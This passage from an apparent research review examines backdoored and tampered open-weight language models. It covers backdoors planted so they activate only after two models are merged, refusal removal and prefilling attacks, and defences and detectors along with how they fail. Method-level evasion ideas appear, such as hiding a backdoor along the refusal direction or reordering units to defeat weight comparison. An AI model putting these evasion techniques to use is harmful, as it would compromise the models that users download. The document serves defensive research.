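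| Models tested | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two original components | 3%, 8% | 1%, 2% | 25%, 22% |
| Originals merged | 2% | 3% | 24% |
| Two altered components | 26%, 29% | 23%, 3% | 23%, 26% |
| Altered components merged | 72% | 81% | 85% |
| Interaction | +48 points | +66 points | +60 points |

In the last row, tampering is the first modification and merging is the second. The row uses the average of the two components wherever the formula needs an unmerged model. Merging the originals barely changed their compliance, so almost all of the increase comes from combining tampering with merging.

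Calling these components "safe apart" overstates how safe some of them were. Both altered Llama 2 models and one altered Llama 3 model answered 23–29% of harmful requests, up from 1–8%. Accuracy on MMLU, the general ability test, fell by 5 to 16 points in every altered component. Anyone who compared them with the originals would have had reason for suspicion. The Mistral components were harder to spot because the originals already answered more than a fifth of the harmful requests.

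The experiment also didn't include a merge of one altered model with one original, so we can't tell how far the attack depends on a user choosing both altered models. Needing both would be a serious obstacle for an attacker in practice.

The attack worked with all four merging methods that Li, Zhang and colleagues tried, with average compliance between 74% and 79%. These averages are close to a worst case, because they searched for the merging settings that did the most damage. Other settings mattered a great deal:

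- When they scaled the combined change to 40% of its full size, the merged Llama 3 model answered only 20% of harmful requests.
- Giving one Mistral component 90% of the weight lowered compliance from 85% to 47%.
- With DARE set to drop 80% of the changes, compliance fell to 14% in Llama 3 but stayed above 63% in Mistral.
- TIES kept compliance at 56% in Llama 3 even when it discarded all but the largest tenth of the changes, and at 88% when it kept half.

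Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested Safety-Aware Merging, a defence that uses safety examples to choose how much weight to give each model. It gave nearly all the weight to one of the two models. They count this as a failure because the user no longer gets a useful merge. However, the defence may have avoided the harmful combination, and the user could take such uneven weights as a sign that something is wrong.

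### One altered component

Chen and colleagues needed to alter only one model, a safety-focused one, which they merged with ordinary fine-tuned models. The merged model was meant to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The table covers merges of two models and gives ranges across the merging methods task arithmetic, TIES and DARE.

| Model family | Altered model alone, with trigger | Merged, without trigger | Merged, with trigger | Clean merge, with trigger |
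|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 8.3–16.7% | 90.8–92.5% | 3.3–6.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2.5–4.2% | 85.8–87.5% | 0–1.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0% | 0% | 95.0–95.8% | 0% |

The starting Llama model complied with 10.0% of triggered requests before merging, so the interaction under task arithmetic is (92.5 − 0) − (6.7 − 10.0), or about +96 percentage points. Adding a second unaltered model to the merge did not weaken the effect, with success rates between 87.5% and 95.0%. The merging method also made little difference. Each rate is based on 120 requests and a keyword test for refusals, but sampling or classification errors are very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

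Even without the trigger, the merged Llama model answered up to 17% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for a clean merge, so careful testing might have revealed a problem. The merged Qwen model refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. In the space of possible weights, a boundary separates models that refuse triggered requests from models that comply. If merging moves the altered model by at most a distance ρ and takes it across the boundary, the model must have started within ρ of the boundary. They argue that ordinary training is unlikely to put a model so close to the boundary, so an attacker has to put it there deliberately.

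### Why testing each component is not enough

This geometry helps distinguish an accidental conflict from a combination designed to fail. When nobody has chosen the components for how they behave together, their individual safety results are useful evidence of the merged model's safety. Most safe models are probably not close to the boundary, and the clean merges in all of these experiments behaved much like their parts. Conflicts such as the one described in *LED-Merging* occur, but an ordinary safety test of the merged model can usually detect them. Changing the scaling factors or protecting the weights that matter for safety may correct them.

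An attacker chooses components because each passes a safety test on its own. A pass therefore gives almost no information about the merged model, since the test shows whether a component is safe but not how close it is to being unsafe. Testing the component more thoroughly does not help, because it does not show the harmful behaviour on its own, even when given the trigger.

Chen and colleagues tested BEAT, a detector that examines each input for signs of a trigger. They measured how often it scored a triggered request as more suspicious than an untriggered one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 50–57% on the altered models alone and 94–100% after merging. The trigger did not work until the models were merged, so BEAT had nothing to detect before then. Even after merging, it can raise an alarm only when someone submits a request that contains the trigger.

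Trial merges would help a platform only if it tested the right combination. *LoRango* (2026) demonstrates this with adapters for image generators. When a user loaded two matched adapters together, they changed the generated image as the attacker intended in 98–99% of cases. Each adapter alone did so in only 3–5% of cases, and mismatched pairs were also designed to stay inactive. The partner adapter serves as the trigger, so the attack needs no special wording in the prompt.

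Twenty adapters can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting different scaling factors. A platform that hosts thousands of adapters cannot test every combination, but someone merging adapters can test the combination they intend to use, with the final model's scaling factors and precision. An ordinary set of harmful requests would expose the problem in the pairs built by Li, Zhang and colleagues, but not in Chen and colleagues' merged Qwen model, which refused every such request until the trigger appeared.

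## Defences tested against attacks they were not built for

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences to help developers prevent problems in merged or fine-tuned models and to help users repair them, but they usually test each defence against the kind of attack it was designed to stop. A model that several people have modified may contain a different kind of change.

### Before, during and after fine-tuning

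Some defences harden a model before anyone fine-tunes it, some constrain the fine-tuning, and others repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models can rely only on hardening, because they have no control over a model once people have downloaded it. Someone who receives a suspect model can usually only repair it.

Vaccine is a hardening method. According to Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, it disturbs the model's activations during safety training, so that the refusals must survive the kind of shift that harmful fine-tuning would cause. If h is an activation and g is the direction of change that would raise the safety loss fastest, the model trains with h replaced by

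h + ρ g/‖g‖

where ρ sets the size of the disturbance. With ρ = 2 and g = (3, 4), which has length 5, the disturbance is (1.2, 1.6). RepNoise, another hardening method, adds noise to the activations for harmful material so that later training has less information to recover.

Safe LoRA repairs an adapter after fine-tuning. It compares the base and instruct models' weights to estimate the direction in which safety training moved them. In the layers where the adapter departs most from that direction, Safe LoRA keeps only the part of the adapter's change that lies along it. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), a change of (0.2, 0.5) becomes (0.2, 0). Antidote also works after fine-tuning. It scores weights by how much they matter for harmful examples and sets the highest-scoring ones to zero.

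Methods that act during fine-tuning gave only modest protection when Li and colleagues tested them, even against the harmful training they were designed to counter. One method, Lisa, alternates between training on the user's examples and on safety examples. It reduced the rate of harmful answers by 5.5 to 12.5 percentage points across five models. For Qwen 4B Instruct, the rate fell from 90% to 77.5%.

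### Repairs that rely on existing refusals

Li and colleagues applied Antidote and Safe LoRA to their jailbreak backdoor. The table shows compliance with harmful requests before and after each repair.

| Model | Antidote, with trigger | Antidote, no trigger | Safe LoRA, with trigger | Safe LoRA, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B base | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 96% → 100% |
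| Llama 3B base | 64% → 98% | 4% → 88% | 74% → 62% | 12% → 14% |
| Llama 3B instruct | 84% → 44% | 0% → 0% | 80% → 70% | 0% → 2% |
| Qwen 4B base | 70% → 70% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 36% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 4B instruct | 4% → 6% | 0% → 0% | 8% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Antidote nearly halved the backdoor's success in Llama 3B Instruct. With 50 prompts per test, the 95% margin on that drop is about 17 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain it. In the base version of the model, Antidote made the backdoor more successful and removed nearly all refusals when the trigger was absent.

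Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model's lack of a safety baseline. The instruct model could refuse harmful requests before the attack, whereas the base model had learned to refuse mainly through the backdoor training. Pruning may have erased this learned behaviour, or it may have left the model writing nonsense. Realignment had much the same effect as pruning, and it too may have left the model writing nonsense.

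The Qwen base model fits this account less well, because after pruning it still refused every request that lacked the trigger. The label "base" therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a model has refusals to preserve.

Safe LoRA did less damage. It lowered the backdoor's success by 8 to 26 points in four of the five models and never raised compliance without the trigger by more than 4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that Safe LoRA is gentler because its projection adjusts weights instead of deleting them. However, only the 26-point drop in Qwen 4B clearly exceeds the margin of error for independent samples. The two Llama 3B models still complied with 62% and 70% of triggered requests.

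A third repair method, BEEAR, depends on refusals more directly. It searches for a disturbance of the activations that makes the model misbehave, then uses the model's own refusals to train it to refuse despite the disturbance. BEEAR reduced the backdoor's success rate from 52% to 0% in the Qwen base model and from 21% to 1% in the instruct version. The rate fell only from 88% to 55% in Llama 3B, and hardly at all in Llama 1B. Even in Llama 3B Instruct, which could refuse, BEEAR raised compliance by 20 points on one of the two sets of harmful requests.

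### Backdoors stored in other weights

Safe LoRA did much worse against the malicious adapter that Li and colleagues merged with a question-answering adapter, reducing compliance by at most about 4 points across two models and two kinds of trigger. The backdoor was in the feed-forward blocks. Li and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the attention layers, which would give Safe LoRA little basis for distinguishing the backdoor from ordinary changes, but they did not measure where the safety-related changes were.

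The two Llama results add little to this argument, because that model had almost no refusals to restore even before the merge. Qwen is the better test. Its compliance stayed at 91% with one kind of trigger and fell from 90% to 87% with the other.

Li and colleagues also tested a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns each piece of text into numbers before the rest of the model processes it. The trigger makes a text classifier choose a fixed label, and it worked 100% of the time before any repair. After they applied Safe LoRA, it still worked at least 99.8% of the time in three of six tests. In the other three, its success rate fell to 80%, 51% and 0%.

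Li and colleagues say the backdoor usually survived because neither Safe LoRA nor Antidote changes the embedding layer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Safe LoRA eliminated the backdoor once. The attack needs both an altered embedding and later weights that turn it into the wrong label, so a repair can succeed by disrupting those weights. Li and colleagues put the altered embeddings back after the repair, so their test measured whether the later weights still produced the wrong label. When Safe LoRA eliminated the backdoor, the classifier's ordinary accuracy also fell from 90.5% to 83.5%. In another case, accuracy fell from 90% to 58% and the backdoor kept working.

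Antidote left the embedding backdoor almost unchanged in all six Llama tests. In Qwen, it reduced the attack's success rate by 37 points on one task and 55 on another, which Li and colleagues interpret as a side effect of general damage to the model. That explanation is plausible for the 55-point drop, where accuracy also fell from 48% to 37.5%, but less convincing for the 37-point drop, where accuracy fell by only one point.

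### Defences aimed at a different behaviour

Hardening the models beforehand did not stop the embedding backdoor either. Li and colleagues applied Vaccine, RepNoise and BackdoorAlign (which trains a model to give safe answers when a secret prefix is present) separately to three base models. They then planted the backdoor and tested three triggers on each hardened model. The backdoor worked 100% of the time in 24 of the 27 tests and 98% of the time in the other three, all with RepNoise on Llama 1B.

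These methods protect refusals, whereas the backdoor changes the label a classifier gives to a film review. The backdoor also uses a part of the model that the methods were not meant to protect, so the experiment can't show whether the goal or the location mattered more. It also can't rule out that hardening had some effect. The attack already worked every time on untouched models, and hardening might have increased the number of examples or training steps the attack needed without changing its final success rate.

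The same three methods gave erratic results against a backdoor written directly into the weights without training. Vaccine raised the attack's success rate from 21% to 40% in one Llama 1B test and lowered it from 40% to 10% in one Llama 3B test. Both results are weak evidence because the hardened models could not do the tasks. The first model classified 49% of texts correctly when there were two possible labels, and the second classified 13% correctly when there were four. Only Qwen did clearly better than guessing on both tasks, and the attack succeeded on Qwen at most 11% of the time even without hardening.

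BEEAR, which teaches a model to refuse, is a clearer example of conflicting goals. Li and colleagues tested it on models that an attacker had trained to refuse harmless requests, a behaviour it could easily reinforce. It barely helped the two Llama models, but it reduced over-refusal in Qwen by 39 and 53 points on the two test sets. A defence with a mismatched goal is therefore likely to fail but can still work, as the dummy-backdoor experiments also showed.

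### Stronger attacks of the expected kind

A defence can also fail against the type of attack it was meant to stop. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, all 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 out of 1, including five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had hardened. The most resistant of these five used TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 but reduced accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from about 45% to 18%.

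Hossain and colleagues then applied seven hardening methods to each of three 8B models. Four left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Two others, including a variant of Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

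Several of these methods were designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also tested an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. They tuned the defences' settings against it, then searched again for the most harmful settings the attacker could use. Booster, which simulates a small harmful update during safety training and teaches the model to limit its effect, improved the most. Tuned Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. Tuning TAR reduced the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

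Under the full-strength attack, every default and tuned version in this experiment still scored at least 0.82. Booster could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company can screen customers' data and limit how long they train, but these restrictions don't apply to someone who has downloaded the weights.

### Refusal removal and prefilling

Defences against harmful fine-tuning make harmful behaviour harder to learn, but a model that already has harmful knowledge from pretraining may give harmful answers once it stops refusing. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* using refusal removal and prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer for it), neither of which involves training.

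Refusal removal and prefilling were also tested on models hardened with TAR or SEAM. SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary training point in opposite directions. A training step that makes the model better at harmful answers therefore makes it worse at everything else. Refusal removal and prefilling don't use such training steps, so they avoid this degradation.

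The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama instruct models answered harmfully.

| Model and safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| 8B, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| 8B, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| 3B, none added | 16% | 37% | 59% | 89% |
| 3B, SEAM | 3% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 3B, TAR | 6% | 3% | 22% | 13% |

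These rates favour the attacker because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted refusal removal as successful if any version answered the request. When they used a single version, chosen in advance on other requests, the success rate for the 8B models was 58% with SEAM and 6% with TAR. SEAM therefore fails even against one well-chosen edit. TAR looks much stronger, but its strength is uncertain because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same full search on another set of requests. TAR also lowered the 8B model's accuracy on MMLU from 68% to 47%.

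Combining the two attacks sometimes achieved more than either alone. The interaction is (80 − 41) − (20 − 3) = +22 points for the 3B model with SEAM, −4 points for the 8B model with SEAM, and −6 points for the 3B model with TAR. An attacker can try both attacks and keep whichever combination works, so the cases where the attacks interfere give a defender little reassurance.

Defences against refusal removal do not transfer well to harmful fine-tuning either. *INSEP* (2026) compared defences on how well they resist refusal removal, then fine-tuned the same small Llama model on harmful data for 100 steps. Every defended version finished within 0.07 of the undefended model's harmfulness score. Its review of earlier work found that researchers had tested each defence against refusal removal on at most one attack of that kind. Casper and colleagues suggest training models against a wider range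 of tampering, since existing methods prepare for only a narrow class.

### Do protections add up?

Most of these experiments pair one attack with one defence, so they cannot show whether two partial defences together would protect a model better than either alone. Li and colleagues state that Vaccine and Lisa complement each other because they act at different stages, but report no experiment that combines them.

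Kuo and colleagues developed ART, which simulates refusal removal during training and makes the model worse at producing harmful answers once its refusals are removed. They added ART to the defences SEAM and TAR on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then attacked each version in two separate ways.

| Defence | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99% |
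| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

TAR and ART together covered both attacks better than either did alone, because TAR mainly resists fine-tuning and ART mainly resists refusal removal. Their effects on a single attack were not additive. Against refusal removal, TAR alone lowered the attack's success rate by 16 points and ART alone by 34, so the sum of the two reductions would predict a rate of 49%. The actual rate was 67%, slightly worse than with ART alone. Adding SEAM to ART was worse still, at 78%.

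In a smaller Gemma model, too, refusal removal succeeded more often when ART was combined with another defence. It succeeded 49% of the time against ART alone, 55% against ART combined with TAR, and 64% against ART combined with SEAM. But the model refused 11% of harmless requests with ART alone, compared with 5% when TAR was added, so combining ART with TAR may still be the better choice.

The training setup can matter more than the choice of defence. Refusal removal worked against TAR on 26% of requests in Kuo and colleagues' first experiment and 83% in this one, although both used the same model and the same source of test requests. Differences of a few percentage points between defences are therefore hard to interpret.

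Akram and colleagues merged Vaccine and Booster into a single training procedure. After harmful fine-tuning, the combination scored 0.315 on an automatic content filter, lower than Vaccine (0.411) or Booster (0.401). But it refused only 20% of requests, compared with 30% for Vaccine and 50% for Booster. They describe this as a trade-off, but they tested only ten prompts and did not include an undefended model for comparison. A second run of the same combination refused 40%.

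A defence can also undo an earlier one. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) applied defences for fairness, safety and privacy in pairs, one after the other. In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but increased the risk the first one targeted. This happened in 30 of the 48 pairs where the fairness defence came first, 18 of 48 with safety first and 9 of 48 with privacy first. Reversing the order or switching models could change the result. These counts do not account for variation between training runs.

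In practice, a model may also undergo an ordinary modification between the defence and the attack. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method that makes a chosen capability harder to acquire. After fine-tuning on economics and then a direct attack, the protected model scored 5.1% on the forbidden material, while an unprotected model put through the same steps scored 6.5%. Without the economics training, the protected model scored 5.4%. The economics training did not undo the protection, which was small to begin with.

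### Filtering the pretraining data

Refusal removal works because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. Developers can try to keep that knowledge out by removing documents on dangerous subjects before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

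Models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed material. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

How much filtering helps depends on how developers do it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical text as a stand-in for harmful material in models with 1.8 billion weights. Undoing RMU, an unlearning method, took 13 times fewer training tokens than teaching the material to a model whose developers had filtered out individual words and phrases about it, but only 1.5 times fewer than when they had filtered out whole documents.

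*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the explanation for O'Brien and colleagues' result. Two models can behave identically but respond differently to training because their weights express the same computation in different ways. The researchers changed how the unfiltered model's weights expressed its computation and, with little compute, reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. If they are right, slow relearning is not good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

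Adding other safeguards to filtering has had mixed results. *DETER* (2026) found that actively suppressing the unwanted subject during pretraining made the subject substantially harder to teach afterwards than filtering alone did. O'Brien and colleagues added false documents about biological threats to the training data, but this did not help and often increased the model's scores on the subject.

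Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each paired with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models answered well, while models with circuit breaking resisted answering. The combination also withstood disturbances of the activations and prompts with worked examples better than filtering alone did.

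No model resisted fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstracts supplied, although the two defences cover each attack separately. This is probably because fine-tuning disables circuit breaking, and filtering offers no protection once the answer is in the prompt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends combining filtering with other defences, since filtering alone is known to fail in this case. The combined attack may do limited practical harm because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the dangerous documents could read them without a model.

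## Detecting a backdoor in a model that has already been altered

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (*Ghost Hunt*) counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July. Most of the uploaders are individuals, and some of the models have millions of downloads. Comparing an abliterated model's file with the original would not reveal whether the uploader added a backdoor while removing the refusals, because it would show only that the weights differ, which is true of every abliterated model.

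Harabor and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights by steering, which pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs. They built one direction without knowing the trigger, using six questions from an Anthropic post about detecting sleeper agents. It did no better than random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor in every model of a family while leaving those models usable. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger.

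In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that, in one backdoored model, directions built from contrasting sentences separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it. A generic direction may pick up the wrong distinction, which may help explain the failure. Detection could still succeed where steering fails, because detecting a backdoor is a different task from switching it off.

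### Watching for changes in refusal

BEAT, the detector that failed on Chen and colleagues' models until the models were merged, checks each input as it arrives. It adds the user's input to the end of a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and measures how much the model's answer changes. If the model has a jailbreak backdoor and the input contains the trigger, the model tends to comply with the probe. Other inputs should leave the refusal mostly unchanged.

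Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, designed BEAT for users who can see only a model's text, not its weights. They collect ten answers to the probe alone and ten to the probe with the input added, keep the first ten words of each, and convert them into vectors that represent their meaning. The score is

the smallest possible value of (1/K) Σ d(yᵢ, y′ᵢ)

where K is the number of answers in each set, y and y′ are answers from the two sets, d is the distance between their vectors, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing the answers. Suppose there are two answers in each set. The model refuses the probe both times, but with the input added it refuses once and complies once. If the distance is 0 between two refusals and 0.8 between a refusal and a compliant answer, the score is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4.

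The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input (one without the trigger), with ties counting as half. For example, if two triggered inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean inputs score 0.5 and 0.1, the triggered input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

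In the original tests on safety-trained versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5, BEAT had an average AUROC of 99.6% and caught every triggered input at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A trigger based on sentence structure was somewhat harder to detect, with an AUROC of 93.7% using one probe and 96.5% using three.

Zhong and Raghunathan later ran BEAT on five of the same backdoored models, allowing 2% false alarms. It caught none of the triggered inputs in three models, 1% in the fourth and 17% in the fifth. The main difference from the original test was the ordinary inputs. Yi and colleagues had used 100 short prompts, while Zhong and Raghunathan used a broad mix of conversations that included jailbreak attempts and instructions about a preceding text. When BEAT adds a request to summarise "the passage above" to a harmful probe, the model may write a harmless summary instead of refusing, which raises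 the score even though there is no trigger. The original result therefore depended partly on how simple the ordinary inputs were.

Abliteration creates a more basic problem for BEAT. Yi and colleagues warn that the method works poorly with a probe the model rarely refuses, because a trigger can't reduce refusals much further. BEAT picks the probe with the most consistent answers, assuming these are refusals, but in an abliterated model they might all be compliant. Many abliterated models still refuse some requests, so a defender who reads the answers may find a usable probe. BEAT would still detect only triggers that remove the remaining refusals, and an attacker has little reason to plant one in a model that already complies with most requests. A backdoor that makes the model issue a malicious command would be more useful to the attacker, and BEAT does not test for this kind of backdoor.

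### A signal that points the wrong way

Li and colleagues tested BEAT on their jailbreak backdoor, using 50 clean and 50 triggered inputs for each model. The last column gives the models' compliance with harmful requests that lacked the trigger, measured before any defence in three of the team's other experiments.

| Model | AUROC | Triggered inputs caught at 5% false alarms | Compliance without trigger |
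|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B base | 39% | 2% | 78–100% |
| Llama 3B base | 4% | 0% | 4–12% |
| Llama 3B instruct | 74% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B base | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B instruct | 49% | 0% | 0% |

With this many inputs, guessing would give an AUROC within about 11 points of 50% in 95% of tests. The Qwen 4B instruct result is indistinguishable from guessing, and the Llama 1B result is borderline.

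The scores of 4% and 10% are much too low to come from guessing. An AUROC of 4% means the triggered input scored lower than the clean one in about 96% of pairs, so the signal is strong but reversed. If the detector treated low scores as suspicious instead of high ones, its AUROC on Llama 3B base would be 96%. The same change would lower the AUROC on the instruct version from 74% to 26%. A defender would need to know whether high or low scores indicate the trigger in a particular model, and finding out normally requires examples that contain the trigger.

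Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the base models' lack of safety training. They argue that clean inputs are "already highly compliant", so adding one to the probe changes the answer more than adding a triggered input does. If they mean compliance with harmful requests, their other results contradict this. The backdoored Qwen base model refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger, and Llama 3B base refused at least 88% of them. Llama 1B complied with most such requests, so by their explanation it should have had the strongest reversal of the three base models, but it had the weakest.

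A different explanation fits these figures better. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the clean inputs in this test were harmful or ordinary requests. If they were ordinary, the models may have answered them instead of refusing the probe, as in the summary example. The trigger may also have stopped working, because the attack trains the model to respond to a passage at the start of a request and BEAT puts the probe before it. A model that missed the trigger would refuse both the probe and the harmful request after it, so triggered inputs would change its answer least. Llama 1B rarely refuses anything, so neither kind of input could change its refusals much.

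Yi and colleagues' tests count against this explanation, because BEAT detected the same type of long trigger every time in three models. For the explanation to hold, the trigger's position would have to matter more in the small base models. Reading the answers to the combined prompts would show whether the trigger still worked there.

The 49% for Qwen 4B instruct may simply mean that BEAT had little to detect, since the backdoor's success rate in that model ranged from 4% to 56% across the other experiments.

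BEAT also did badly on backdoors that don't affect refusals. Li and colleagues tried it on their embedding backdoor, which makes a text classifier choose a fixed label. BEAT's AUROC ranged from 34% to 93% across six tests, but it caught at most 2% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the test with the 93% AUROC, it caught 1%. A detector can have an AUROC as high as 95% and still catch almost no triggered inputs at that false-alarm rate, if the highest-scoring 5% of clean inputs score above nearly all the triggered ones.

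### Comparing a model with its starting point

The method in *Watch the Weights* doesn't depend on refusals. It subtracts the weights of the model before fine-tuning from those of the model after it, then breaks the difference for each weight matrix into simpler parts:

W(after) − W(before) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output, the matching v is the input pattern that produces this change, and σ is the strength of the change. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They run the model on ordinary conversations and record how closely its activations align with each direction. The method later flags any input whose alignment with at least one direction falls outside the recorded range.

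This design limits false alarms. If a new ordinary input is drawn from the same distribution as the earlier ones, its chance of being the highest or lowest of n inputs along a given direction is 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, that is 4%. The measured rates were lower:

| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered inputs flagged | False alarms |
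|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| All weights updated, three kinds of trigger | 56–99% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, average of five models | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The results for full fine-tuning are averages, and individual results varied widely. For a two-part trigger, the detection rate ranged from 8% to 100% across 15 saved versions of three models.

Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the weakest LoRA result, 67%, arose because the trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations, which would have made the trigger look normal. When they repeated the training with rarer words, the share of triggered inputs flagged before the model answered rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words therefore explain only part of the weakness.

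All these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, but the method can also detect other changes. In three models that had been through unlearning, it flagged 36–95% of questions about the unlearned subject, with false-alarm rates below 2%.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, and found that this helped an auditor identify hidden behaviours. Their test models included some with backdoors and others with emergent misalignment. Like *Watch the Weights*, the approach needs a copy of the model from before the suspicious change.

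### When the reference is altered or missing

It isn't obvious which earlier copy of an abliterated model to use. Let W₀ be the original weights, A the change from refusal removal, B the change that adds a backdoor, and C the change from a user's fine-tuning.

| Model under test | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| W₀ + A + B | W₀ + A | B |
| W₀ + A + B | W₀ | A + B |
| W₀ + A + B + C | W₀ + A + B | C |

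The first comparison isolates the backdoor, but it requires a clean copy of the abliterated model, which the uploader may never have published. The last comparison is the most misleading. A user who fine-tunes a backdoored upload and compares the result with that upload will see only their own changes, because subtraction cancels the backdoor. Correctly identifying a model's parent is therefore not enough, because the parent may already be compromised.

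The second comparison is often the practical choice, because the original developer's weights are usually public. Its success depends on the shape of A. Editing a weight matrix to suppress a single refusal direction r gives

A = −r(rᵀW₀)

Every column of A is a multiple of r, so the edit takes up only one of the 20 directions that Zhong and Raghunathan monitor for each matrix. A backdoor that changes other directions could still be visible.

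Suppose the refusal direction r is (1, 0) and a small weight matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Removing refusal changes the first row to (0, 0) and leaves the second unchanged. If the second row in the uploaded model is (0.1, 3), something other than refusal removal added the 0.1. A defender could check a real model the same way, by taking the difference between the original and uploaded weights, removing the part that lies along r, and inspecting the rest. But rounding would also leave small differences, and an attacker could try to hide the backdoor along r.

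Many models that no longer refuse have been changed more broadly, such as by editing several directions or fine-tuning on compliant answers. If such a change adds 30 directions to a matrix, all stronger than the backdoor's, the backdoor's direction won't be among the top 20 that are monitored. Monitoring more directions could cover it, but would raise the bound on false alarms in proportion.

The five reinforcement-learning models are a partial test of whether one change can hide another, because the same training taught them to refuse harmful requests and to comply with them when the trigger appeared. Zhong and Raghunathan measured how far each input's activations in the trained model were from those in the starting model, and flagged unusually large distances. In one model, this method flagged 12% of harmful requests with the trigger and 72% of those without it, apparently because safety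 training had changed the activations more than the backdoor had.

The weight-based method flagged 99–100% of triggered requests in the same five models. Examining directions separately can therefore reveal a backdoor that a single measure of total change misses. This is encouraging for abliterated models, but the experiment used the true starting model as its reference, and both changes came from one training run. The result does not show how well the method works when the reference is compromised or when someone adds a small backdoor after a much larger edit.

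An attacker can also make a good reference model useless. Zhong and Raghunathan note that reordering a model's internal units would defeat their weight subtraction, just as it would disrupt a merge. The total difference between the weights would be suspiciously large, so a defender could notice the reordering but still not find the backdoor.

They also tried the method without a reference model, decomposing the fine-tuned model's weights instead of the difference between the two models' weights. With a false-alarm rate of about 10%, it flagged every triggered request in two of the five models, 43–45% in two others, and 7% in the fifth, which is below the false-alarm rate. They suspect that patterns left over from the model's random initial weights obscure the signal.

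### Working without refusals or a reference

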